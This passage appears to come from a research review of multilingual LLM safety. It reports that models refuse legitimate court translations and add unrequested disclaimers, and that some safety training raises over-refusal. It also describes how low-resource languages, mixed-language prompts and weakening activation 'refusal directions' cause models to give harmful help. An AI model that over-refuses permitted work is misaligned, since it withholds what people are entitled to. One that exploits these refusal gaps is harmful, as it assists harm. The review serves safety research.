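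Refusals also fell in newer models. GPT-4o, an older model, refused none of 400 open-ended medical questions in English, but 6 in Swahili and 8 in Zulu. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, refused none in either language. With no refusals in 400 trials, the over-refusal rate for such questions is probably below about 0.7%. The questions were harmless, so this result doesn't directly show whether the models would refuse a harmful request in Zulu. It does mean that poor comprehension, which made most of Llama's Somali answers useless, no longer offers much protection. A model that can answer clinical questions in Zulu can presumably also give coherent harmful help if it fails to refuse.

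### Translations that change the request

Testers who compare a model's behavior in two languages usually assume that the requests are the same in both. *HealMed* measured how much translation errors can affect a score by comparing the original machine translation of each question with a version that two bilingual medical experts had corrected. The experts had rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Yet their corrections changed accuracy on the questions by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, raising it on some sets of questions and lowering it on others.

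Translation errors probably affect refusals less than medical exam results, because a clumsy translation usually preserves the general subject of a request, while a single wrong term can ruin an exam question. Still, Opus 4.6's harmless response rates differ by at most 0.76 points between any two languages, and the translations could easily cause differences that small.

An accurate translation may also lose what made the request harmful. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore-led test in ten languages by government institutes from eight countries and the European Union. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, wrote the prompts for readers from Hong Kong but judged the responses by the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada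 in 2016, so the request involved no copyright violation there. The Canadian team also found that machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly slipped into Mandarin and needed heavy correction.

Faruna wrote prompts directly in each West African language instead of translating them, which makes them more natural. But the English prompts were blunt, while the others placed the request in a culturally familiar frame, such as a historical story or a record of folklore. The drop from 90% to between 35% and 55% therefore reflects changes in both language and framing. Faruna reports that framing made the model more compliant in English too but that language mattered more, without giving separate figures. Running the framed prompts in English would have separated the two effects.

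Familiarity may also contribute to the gap. Dahir's English requests come from collections that developers may well have used in training, while the Somali versions had almost certainly never appeared anywhere. A model trained to refuse a particular English sentence might do worse on any new wording of it, even in English. Dahir proposes adding a control group of new English paraphrases, which would show how much of the gap is due to familiarity.

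Automatic checks on translations can remove whole subjects from a test. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated parts of harmful requests into Chinese and Spanish and had a model check that each result kept its original intent. The checking model rejected 24 English prompts about copyright that the researchers had not changed. Because a request had to pass in every version, only 190 of 245 remained in the analysis, and none of those were about copyright.

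### Graders that misread the response

If grading errors are more common in one language than another, the safety gap between the two will look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 10% of responses in both English and Japanese. If the grader catches every case in English but only half of those in Japanese, the model will seem five percentage points safer in Japanese.

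Faruna's grader counted a response as a refusal if it was very short or contained an English phrase such as "I cannot" or "apologize", so a full-length refusal written entirely in Yoruba would count as compliance. Faruna acknowledges this problem. Nobody knows how many refusals the grader missed, and with 14 prompts in each language, a few would be enough to change the results. Translating the phrases would only partly help, because the annotators in the government exercise noticed that responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which would be impolite, and redirected the user instead.

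Language models grade responses more accurately than lists of phrases do, but their accuracy varies by language. Vij and colleagues had people check a model judge's labels. The judge's labels differed from theirs on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean, and on 5% or less in English, Malay, Cantonese and Swahili. The amount of available text doesn't explain that order, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. The judge often marked these responses as acceptable because of the warning, which made the models look safer than they were.

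Zhou and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction. They used two judges from different companies, and two people labeled a sample of 185 responses without seeing the judges' labels. The judges matched the final human labels on whether a response was a refusal in 182 and 183 cases, and on whether it gave harmful help in 178 and 177. The people found 15 harmful responses, and the judges marked 20 and 21. In an earlier pilot, replacing one judge with the other had raised the measured share of harmful responses from 6.4% to 17.4% for the same set of responses.

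Changing the judge affected the difference between two versions of a prompt much less than it affected the rates themselves. In the main experiment, the key differences moved by at most 1.1 points. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies with different graders. The Japanese result shows why even comparisons within a study need caution, because errors cancel only if the judge makes them equally often in both languages.

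Refusals are also easier to grade than harm, which may be why so many studies report refusal rates. But the rates of refusal and harmful help do not add up to 100%. In one of Zhou's mixed-language conditions, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 84.7% of requests and gave harmful help in 11.6%, so at least 3.7% of its responses did neither. In Somali, 81% of Llama's responses did neither.

### Decisions that change with the language

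The government exercise offers perhaps the best evidence on how much of the gap is real, because human annotators judged whether each response was both safe and relevant. It tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on up to 699 prompts in each language. Vij and colleagues call the models A and B without revealing which is which. On average, model A gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time and model B 73.7%. Results in other languages were usually somewhat lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points.

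Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the label mismatches between English responses and their counterparts in other languages to real differences in what the model wrote, and the rest to inconsistent annotation. They ran most prompts only once, so some of the real differences would probably also appear between two runs in English. The team settled on single runs after finding that repeated runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough.

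The size of the gap depended on the kind of harm. Both models were weakest on prompts that tried to override their instructions, especially outside English. At least one of them gave acceptable responses to only about half of those prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Both did best on intellectual property. On privacy, they did worse in English than in other languages, scoring below the best of those languages by about 8 points for model A and 14 for model B. The models also differed from each other by up to 31 points in Kiswahili. A single figure for the gap between English and other languages would hide most of these differences, and a developer could not safely assume that models perform best in English.

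The models gave about as many unacceptable responses in Cantonese as in English, but not always to the same requests. Some requests got an acceptable response only in English and about as many got one only in Cantonese, so the average gap was close to zero despite these flips. In most of these cases, the two responses actually differed in content.

A prompt can also mix languages, as bilingual people's messages often do. Zhou and colleagues divided each request into the words that ask for something and the words that describe what is wanted. For example, "Write a guide to boiling an egg" would split into "Write a guide" and "boiling an egg". They translated one or both parts of 190 harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish, kept the rest in English, and tested the requests on four models. Mixing languages made three of the models give harmful help more often, while the rate for GPT-5.4-mini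 stayed close to zero.

They then compared prompts in which only one part was in the other language, and measured how much it mattered which part that was:

| Model | Difference in refusal rate, Spanish | Difference in refusal rate, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.3 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepSeek | 5.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.7 points | 2.6 points |

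Only the Spanish result for Mistral remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the researchers added that model after seeing the results for Gemini and DeepSeek. The two parts also differ in length, so the amount of translated text may matter as much as its role in the sentence. Poor comprehension does not seem to explain the differences. Gemini correctly identified both parts in about 70% of the prompts, and among requests it understood in both versions, the differences were 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese.

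The effects are modest, but they appear even in Spanish and Chinese, two of the best-represented languages in training data. If a refusal can depend on which half of a sentence is in Spanish, more training text in a language is not enough by itself to make decisions consistent. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in each of the nine language combinations, so a model can come close to consistency on a test like this one.

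### The language of the answer

A user can write in one language and ask for the answer in another. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, studied this in a setting where it comes up every day, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Staff there use language models to draft translations and summaries of rulings in several languages, and the rulings in criminal cases often describe violence and sexual abuse. Every refusal is an over-refusal because the work is legitimate.

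The researchers took 100 passages from published rulings and prepared each in German, French, Italian and English. They then asked five open models to translate or summarize the passages, separately varying the language of the passage, the instruction and the output. They ran each of the resulting 5,200 prompts three times, and three model judges voted on whether each response was a refusal.

The output language had a large effect on how often some models refused. When translating, Llama 3.3 70B refused 13.6% of the time when the output language was French, 5.4% for English, 4.6% for Italian and 1.9% for German, so it refused more than seven times as often for French as for German. The refusal rate of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, varied less, from 4.4% for English to 9.0% for Italian. Qwen3 32B never refused.

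Some models showed caution without refusing. Gemma 4 31B hardly ever refused to translate, but it added a warning or disclaimer to 41.2% of the translations it wrote in English and 20% to 24% of those in the other three languages. A court clerk who needs a faithful translation would have to remove the warning, but Gemma would still score almost perfectly on a test that counts only refusals.

Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute these patterns to safety training that covers languages unevenly. The most affected language differs from model to model, which fits that explanation better than one specific to French. They did not examine the training data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

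The two models that refused often, Llama and GPT-OSS, did so more when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the language of the output. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. For a model that refuses 5% of the time, a factor of 2.6 would raise the rate to about 12%. The passage and the requested output were the same in both cases, so the difference can't be due to a translation changing the sensitive material. About 27% of the variation was random differences between runs of the same prompt.

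These results make it harder to say what a complete test across languages would include. When a model is asked to summarize a document, the document, the instruction and the summary can each be in a different language. Wuhrmann's team considered only cases in which the instruction matches the document or the summary, since few people would write it in a third language. With n languages, that leaves n(2n − 1) combinations for every request, or 28 for the study's four languages and 91 for the seven in Anthropic's tests. A test that translates each entire prompt and lets the model reply in the same language would cover 7 of those 91.

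## How the model represents a harmful request in different languages

When a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili, it may not have represented the Swahili version as harmful, or it may have represented it as harmful and still not refused. A tester cannot tell which from the response alone. The first failure probably requires much more training in Swahili to fix, while the second might need only a small adjustment.

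Each layer of a network turns a prompt into a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Here, saying that a network "recognizes" harm means only that its activations for harmful prompts differ consistently from those for harmless prompts. The activations then contain information about harm, even if nothing later in the network uses it.

### Finding a refusal direction

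To look for this information, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through a model, average the activations for each set and subtract:

r = (average activation for harmful prompts) − (average activation for harmless prompts)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (6, 2) and (8, 4), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 2) and (3, 4). The averages are (7, 3) and (2, 3), and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives r = (5, 0). The two sets differ only in the first number. A prompt's score is how far its activation extends along r, which here is the activation's first number.

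A difference between averages could come from anything that distinguishes the two sets. If all the harmful prompts were commands and all the harmless ones were questions, r might just mark commands. Researchers therefore test r by strengthening or weakening the component of the activations along it while the model is running, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether refusals become more or less common. If they do, r is a refusal direction, because it influences the decision to refuse and is not just correlated with it.

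### How far the English direction transfers

Researchers first found refusal directions in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They machine-translated a set of English prompts, with 572 harmful test prompts in each language. The English direction also controlled refusals in the other languages. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening the English direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in most of those languages. Weakening a direction taken from English, German, Chinese or Thai sharply reduced refusals in every language. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel.

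Yoruba was a partial exception. Gemma complied with about 58% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, and strengthening the English direction reduced this only to 28%.

A shared direction does not explain why refusals fail more often outside English. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which they measured with a silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from the other prompts in its own set and b its average distance from the prompts in the other set. The score is

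(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

averaged over all prompts. It is close to 1 for two tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 for sets that overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, English scored 0.50, while German, Thai and Chinese scored between 0.22 and 0.24. English also had the highest score in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, although in Gemma its lead over German was only 0.02.

The score does not predict refusals well, though. In Llama, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, yet the model complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. The researchers explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even when the two sets are close together. Because the score measures distance relative to spread, a high score doesn't mean the distance is large enough to trigger a refusal.

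In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and repeated the experiments on one model, Qwen 2.5 14B.

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Compliance after strengthening the English direction | Silhouette score |
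|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

The English direction had an effect in all three new languages, but in Tajik and Bashkir the model still complied with more than 40% of harmful requests. Ivanova concludes that the direction transfers to different languages to varying degrees.

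Transfer the other way was weaker. Ivanova computed directions from Tajik and Bashkir prompts and measured the effect of weakening them as a share of existing refusals, because a model that already complies 92% of the time has few refusals to remove. By this measure, neither direction had a clear effect in its own language or in the other. Ivanova concludes that such directions don't reliably work in any language. That is a little too strong, since the Tajik direction had a substantial effect in Belarusian.

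The poor results for Tajik and Bashkir may be partly due to noise. The method discards harmful prompts that the model is not inclined to refuse, probably most of them in these two languages, so the averages may be based on few prompts. Translation may also have affected the results. Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones. The Bashkir signal also matched the English one better in later layers than in the layer used for the main test, so measuring a single layer can miss a signal that appears in another.

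### Four African languages

The lowest estimates of transfer come from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three models, using harmful prompts that native speakers had corrected after machine translation. If r is the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts and q is the same difference in another language, their main measure is

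retained signal = (q · r) / (r · r)

where the dot stands for multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. The retained signal is 100% if q equals r, 0 if q is at right angles to r, and negative if q points partly the opposite way.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
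| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

All the values are below 10% except the one for Swahili in Llama, and half are negative. In a separate check, the models gave standard refusal phrases a combined probability of about 1% as replies to harmful prompts.

Oppong and colleagues also rewrote the prompts to fit local culture. The differences for the literal and localized versions had cosine similarities of 0.95 or more. They take this as evidence that the models encode the same concept in both versions without connecting it to refusal. That evidence is weak because they subtracted the same average for harmless prompts from both versions, so anything unusual about the harmless prompts would appear in both differences and make them look alike.

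The harmless prompts differed considerably between languages. The English ones came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel translations, and the rest from general instruction data. The measured differences therefore reflect the type of text as well as harm. The study also involved no interventions and describes its evidence as correlational.

### Harm that the model detects but does not act on

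Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that models usually still encode information about harm when a request is in a low-resource language. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

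The researchers computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages together and scored prompts in every language along it. They measured how well the scores detected harm using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, and the researchers had to strengthen the direction more in those languages to reach the peak refusal rate.

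Their repair uses this finding by having a small classifier decide from a prompt's activations whether the prompt is harmful. If so, the system strengthens the direction. Otherwise, the system weakens the direction. The classifier is trained on high-resource languages and then calibrated on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, mostly to find the right threshold. The model's own weights do not change.

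The table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages:

| Model | Unmodified | Repair using high-resource data only | Repair with 32 + 32 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 points | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 points | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3 points | 38.6 | 42.4 |

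Gemma and Qwen got most of the benefit without any examples in the target language, but Llama got worse without them. With only a few examples, the calibrated repair raised refusals of harmful requests across the three models from 43.9% to 67.2% and over-refusals from 9.9% to 12.7%.

The exact refusal rates are less certain. Aziz and colleagues checked the grader's labels on 600 responses by hand and found that 32 of the 146 it had marked as refusals were not refusals. Most of its errors were of this kind, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower.

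### Whether the findings conflict

Both studies tested two of the same models and two of the same languages. Oppong's team found that Qwen and Llama retained little or none of the English signal in Amharic, but Aziz's team could detect harm in Amharic with the same models.

A toy example shows how both could be right. Suppose harmful requests in English score 10 on the refusal direction, harmless ones score 0, and the model refuses anything above 5. In a low-resource language, harmful requests score 1 and harmless ones 0, with very little spread. Every harmful request still scores above every harmless one, so the AUC is 1, as in English. The silhouette score would also be close to 1 in both languages, since it depends on distance relative to spread. But the retained signal is only (1 × 10) / (10 × 10) = 10%, and the model refuses nothing because no score exceeds 5.

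In this example, the model has the information it needs, and a threshold of 0.5 for that language would make every decision correct. A few dozen labeled requests would be enough to find that threshold. The example fits the success of the calibration and the lower scores that Aziz's team observed.

It does not explain the negative values. If harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones, the AUC would normally be below 0.5, but Aziz's team found it far above chance in every low-resource language. The unmatched harmless prompts may explain them. For example, harmful requests in Amharic might score 1 and comparable harmless requests 0, while ordinary text from a different collection scores 2 because of its style. Comparing the harmful requests with that text gives a difference of −1, even though the model correctly separates harmful from harmless requests. The two studies also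 computed their directions from different languages and layers, so they may have measured slightly different things.

The angles in Oppong's data don't fit the toy example either. In the toy example, the difference in the low-resource language points the same way as the English one and is a tenth as long. In Oppong's data, the differences are nearly at right angles to the English one, with cosine similarities mostly between −0.15 and 0.15. Dividing the retained signal by the cosine similarity shows that they are between 28% and 60% as long as the English one. Most of the signal was therefore lost because the differences point in a different direction, and lowering a threshold on the English direction would recover little of it.

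The repair also left failures that a threshold can't explain. Among the harmful requests that Qwen still didn't refuse, the classifier had marked 67.8% as harmful, so the system had strengthened the direction without getting a refusal. The share was 50.3% for Llama and 6.3% for Gemma. In Amharic, the classifier marked 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen as harmful, but Qwen refused fewer than half of those.

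Some of these failures may be garbled or irrelevant responses rather than harmful answers, because the grader was instructed to count such responses as non-refusals. Oppong's team found that Qwen 2.5 often produced corrupted text in Amharic, and Dahir's Somali tests had the same problem. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested comprehension directly by asking models to identify the goal of a request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did so in 99.2% of cases in English but in only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages.

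When the models understood requests in the other languages, they gave harmful responses about as often as in English (71.0% compared with 67.9%). The rate for requests they did not understand was 53.7%, lower than the 63.8% for the same requests in English. These models gave harmful responses to most requests even in English, so switching languages could remove few refusals.

Aziz's AUC figures may also overstate how well models recognize harmful requests. The harmless prompts in that study were ordinary instructions that had little in common with the harmful ones, so a model could tell them apart by vocabulary alone. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) replaced them with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this lowered the AUC by 0.003 in English, 0.017 in other high-resource languages,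 0.042 in medium-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource ones. A drop of 0.276 from 0.90 would leave an AUC of 0.62, only modestly better than guessing.

This is the best evidence against the view that the model recognizes harmful requests and only fails to refuse them. A calibrated threshold can't help much when the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, because the model would have to refuse many harmless questions to catch the harmful ones. Translation may account for part of the drop, because a word like "kill" that is harmless in English computing jargon may have only its violent meaning in another language.

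Wang's and Aziz's teams compute almost the same difference between averages, but Wang's team calls it a refusal direction and Aziz's team calls it a harmfulness direction. Refusal and harmfulness are hard to separate in languages where a model refuses nearly all harmful requests. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) tried to separate them in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. It found a weak signal of harm in the middle layers, while the change that produced the refusal came later and at right angles to that signal. If other models work the same way, they can fail either to detect harm or to produce a refusal, and the share of each kind of failure could differ by model and language.

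### Shared safety pathways

The studies so far treat refusal as a single direction. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the parts of the network that produce it. They identified neurons that contributed to refusals but not to ordinary answers, then traced which of these acted together from one layer to the next. They call the resulting chains safety pathways.

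One study examined English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Nepali. A small part of the English pathways also appeared in each of the other languages, and the model tended to be safer in languages that shared more of them. Disabling the shared pathways made harmful answers much more common, while disabling the same number of random pathways changed little.

Miao's team then trained only the weights in the English safety pathways, which make up 0.46% to 0.71% of each model. The training data were harmful requests paired with refusals, in English and in translation. In one test, the share of harmful Swahili requests that got a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 48.6% to 1.4%. To check whether the choice of pathways mattered, the researchers also trained the same number of random pathways. These are the average shares of harmful requests that got a harmful answer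 in a second test:

| Model | Before training | After training random pathways | After training safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.93% | 9.61% | 2.54% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 28.11% | 26.94% | 8.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.91% | 8.96% | 4.97% |

For Gemma and Qwen, almost all of the gain depended on training the right pathways. For Llama, training random pathways produced about 85% of the gain, so most of the improvement must have come from the training data. The evidence for special pathways connecting languages is therefore much stronger in Gemma and Qwen.

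The method also worked in languages left out of the training data. Miao and colleagues tested Gemma in five languages, each time after training on all the others. The average share of harmful answers fell from 3.66% to 0.66% on the first test and from 10.10% to 3.87% on the second. This is encouraging for languages with no safety data, though none of the five, which included Korean and Hungarian, was as poorly covered as Bashkir or Twi. Training on English alone worked less well, with Qwen giving harmful answers to 23.39% of requests on the second test, compared with 8.29% when the data included other languages.

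After the training, Llama's over-refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from 6.4% to 4.0%, but Qwen's rose from 1.6% to 5.6%. These prompts are in English, so the test would not reveal new over-refusals in Swahili or Nepali, where the training had its largest effects.

These results support the idea that a model uses some of the same mechanisms to refuse requests in different languages. They don't settle the dispute over recognition, because training a pathway could improve how the model detects harm, how it responds to it, or both.

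### Paraphrases in activation space

Paraphrases within one language should be an easier case than translations, since they share most of their vocabulary and grammar. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) studied paraphrases in nine models in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, using 1,400 groups of generated sentences. A group might start with a question about the official language of France and add 20 paraphrases of it, ten questions on a related subject, such as France's currency, and ten on an unrelated subject, such as South American rivers.

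For each group, the researchers looked for directions in activation space with a high value of

(variation when the meaning changes) / (variation when only the wording changes)

A direction with a ratio of 100 would vary strongly with meaning and hardly at all with wording. Such directions were found in every model, mostly in the middle and later layers. Paraphrases cluster together along these directions, while sentences with different meanings lie further apart.

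To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers replaced the part of one sentence's activations along them with the same part from another sentence. They measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The average divergence was between 0.034 and 0.052 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, between 0.34 and 0.43 when it came from a sentence in the same group with a different meaning, and about 0.98 when it came from another group.

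These results make it plausible that a refusal learned from one wording often carries over to others. But the directions are specific to each group, so those unaffected by wording in a question about France may be affected by it in a question about cooking. The rest of the activations also affect the output, since predictions shifted noticeably when Dasgupta and colleagues exchanged only that part between paraphrases. They used synthetic sentences, did not test other languages systematically, and did not measure refusals.

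Even a tight cluster does not guarantee a consistent decision. Suppose four paraphrases of a request score 4.8, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.2 on the refusal direction, while unrelated requests score close to 0 or 10. A model with a threshold of 5 would still answer two of the paraphrases and refuse the other two. If every wording scores within d of the cluster's center, we can be sure they all get the same decision only when the center is more than d from the threshold. The size of the cluster gives us d but not the center's distance from the threshold.

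The small divergences measured for paraphrases are large enough to change a close decision. If the probability of a refusal falls from 57% to 43% and nothing else about the prediction changes, the KL divergence is about 0.04, which is within the range measured for paraphrases. A model that always picks the more likely option would switch from refusing to answering.

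## Why rephrasing and translation do not form a symmetry group

Developers can build a network whose output is guaranteed not to depend on the order of a list, because reorderings form a symmetry group. If rewordings formed one too, developers could use the same method to build a model whose refusals never depend on wording. We can test whether they do by checking them against the definition of a group.

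### What a group requires

A group is a set G with a rule for combining any two of its elements, written gh, that meets four conditions, known as the group axioms:

- Closure: if g and h are in G, then gh is in G.
- Associativity: (gh)k = g(hk).
- Identity: G contains an element e with eg = ge = g for every g.
- Inverses: every g has a partner g⁻¹ in G with g⁻¹g = gg⁻¹ = e.

For reorderings g and h of a list, gh means "do h, then g", e leaves the list unchanged, and g⁻¹ undoes g.

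A group acts on a set of texts if each element g turns every text x into a text g·x, with e·x = x for the identity element e and g·(h·x) = (gh)·x. The orbit of x is the set of all texts g·x that x leads to as g ranges over the group. Every text leads to itself (identity), if x leads to y then y leads to x (inverses), and if x leads to y and y leads to z then x leads to z (closure). A relation with these three properties is called an equivalence relation. It divides the texts into separate classes, and an invariant model gives the same output for every text in a class. A relation that lacks any of the three properties can't match the orbits of any group.

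### Encodings

Shifting the letters of the alphabet is an exact example of a group. A shift by k moves each letter k places forward, wrapping around from z to a, so a shift by 1 turns "egg" into "fhh". There are 26 shifts, from k = 0 to k = 25. A shift by 20 followed by a shift by 10 is a shift by 30, which is the same as a shift by 4. The shift by 0 is the identity, and a shift by 26 − k undoes a shift by k. The shifts therefore form a group of 26 elements, and the orbit of "egg" contains 26 strings.

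Shifts can form a group without preserving meaning. Shifting each letter by 3 turns "cold" into "frog", so the two words are in the same orbit, and a model invariant to shifts would have to treat them alike. Shifted text keeps its meaning only for a reader who knows the shift.

Other encodings, such as the character codes that computers use, must be modified to fit the definition. An element of a group has to act on every text, but a decoder can't act on the word "egg" because "egg" is not the code for anything. We can fix this by recording content and format separately, as (egg, plain) and (egg, coded), and using a group with two elements, one that switches the format and one that leaves it alone.

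Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, point out that many changes to a prompt become exact in this way if they act on a structured object that the text describes. Their main example is a graph, a set of numbered points with links between some of them. Renumbering the points changes the description but not the graph. A graph with 20 points has 20! (about 2.4 × 10^18) renumberings, which form a group.

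Program code can also have exact symmetries. The instructions x = 2 and y = 4 can go in either order, but x = 2 and y = x + 1 cannot, because the second instruction uses the result of the first. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2024) represents these dependencies as a graph and proves that the rearrangements that leave the graph unchanged form a group. The group differs from program to program, but software can compute it from the code. The group covers only some of the changes that preserve what a program does.

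The object that a request in ordinary language represents would have to be its meaning, which nobody knows how to write down exactly.

### Paraphrase rules

Without such an object, a paraphrase rule has to work on the words themselves. Consider a rule that replaces "big" with "large" and leaves every other word alone. It turns both "a big egg" and "a large egg" into "a large egg". The original sentence can't be recovered from the result, so the rule has no inverse and can't belong to a group.

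Swapping "big" and "large" wherever they occur is its own inverse, because doing it twice restores the original text. The swap and the identity therefore form a group of two elements. But the swap also turns "by and large" into "by and big". We could exempt that phrase and every other exception, but the list of exceptions would amount to a record of where the two words mean the same thing, which is what we wanted the rule to determine.

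In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the philosopher Quine (1951) gave similar counterexamples for "bachelor" and "unmarried man". Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" does not preserve the meaning of "bachelor of arts", and it makes the true statement that "bachelor" has fewer than ten letters false. Quine considered treating such phrases and quotations as single words, but noted that this would need a prior account of what a word is.

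Rules that apply to only some sentences can still form a groupoid, a structure in which every step has an inverse but some steps can't be combined. A groupoid still divides the texts its steps connect into separate classes. Changes in meaning that build up over several steps are harder to repair.

### Drift

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight language models paraphrase English sentences and then repeatedly paraphrase their own output, for 15 rounds in total. The models tended to settle into alternating between two similar forms instead of returning to the original sentence. If a paraphraser were a reversible rule on a finite set of texts, repeating it would eventually bring back the original. In one example, a sentence about 51 senators "steamrolling the opposition" ended up alternating between versions in which a majority dominated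 or overpowered "the minority", which is close in meaning but no longer mentions the opposition.

The researchers also measured how well a model could predict each text after seeing its paraphrase. Predictions were poor in the early rounds and improved later, so the original was hard to recover, while texts in the final cycle were easy to recover from each other. Within the cycle, paraphrasing works almost like a swap, but the steps leading into it have no inverse.

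Translation also loses information. German distinguishes the familiar "du" from the formal "Sie", but English uses "you" for both, so "Wie lange kochst du ein Ei?" and "Wie lange kochen Sie ein Ei?" both become "How long do you boil an egg?" As with "big" and "large", two texts become one, and no translation back into German can recover both.

Wang's team also tested this by having a model translate paragraphs back and forth, then scoring how closely each text matched the version two steps earlier. Translation scored 0.87, whereas a true inverse would have scored 1, meaning an exact match every time. The team calls translation and paraphrasing "invertible" in the loose sense that a model can reconstruct something like the earlier text.

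Rewording can change a text's content as well as its form, which is easy to check when the text describes a graph. Tahmasebi and Weber had a language model reword descriptions of graphs. The reworded text still described the same graph 88% of the time for graphs with 12 points and 67% of the time for graphs with 24. If each round of rewording independently had an 88% chance of preserving the graph, and errors never canceled out, the text would still describe the original graph 53% of the time after five rounds and 28% of the time after ten.

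They then asked a model to count the links in each graph from many versions of its description, and combined the answers. For graphs with 24 points, the combined answer was right 100% of the time with exact renumberings and 87% with paraphrases, even after they had removed the paraphrases that changed the graph. When a model paraphrased prompts for itself, the results were near duplicates and did not improve its accuracy. Freer paraphrasing would give more varied wordings but might change the question. Tahmasebi and Weber state that their mathematical guarantees require a known, exact symmetry.

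### Similarity is not transitive

Instead of using rules, a developer could count two texts as the same request if their similarity meets a threshold. ParaGuard required a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 between sentence vectors. Every text is similar to itself, and similarity works the same in both directions, but this relation is not an equivalence relation because it is not transitive.

Suppose three sentences have vectors at angles of 0, 50 and 100 degrees. The cosine of 50 degrees is 0.64, so the first sentence matches the second and the second matches the third. The cosine of 100 degrees is −0.17, so the first does not match the third. The orbits of a group cannot produce this pattern of matches. If the group contained a g that turned the first sentence into the second and an h that turned the second into the third, it would also contain hg, which turns the first into the third,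 so those two would have to match.

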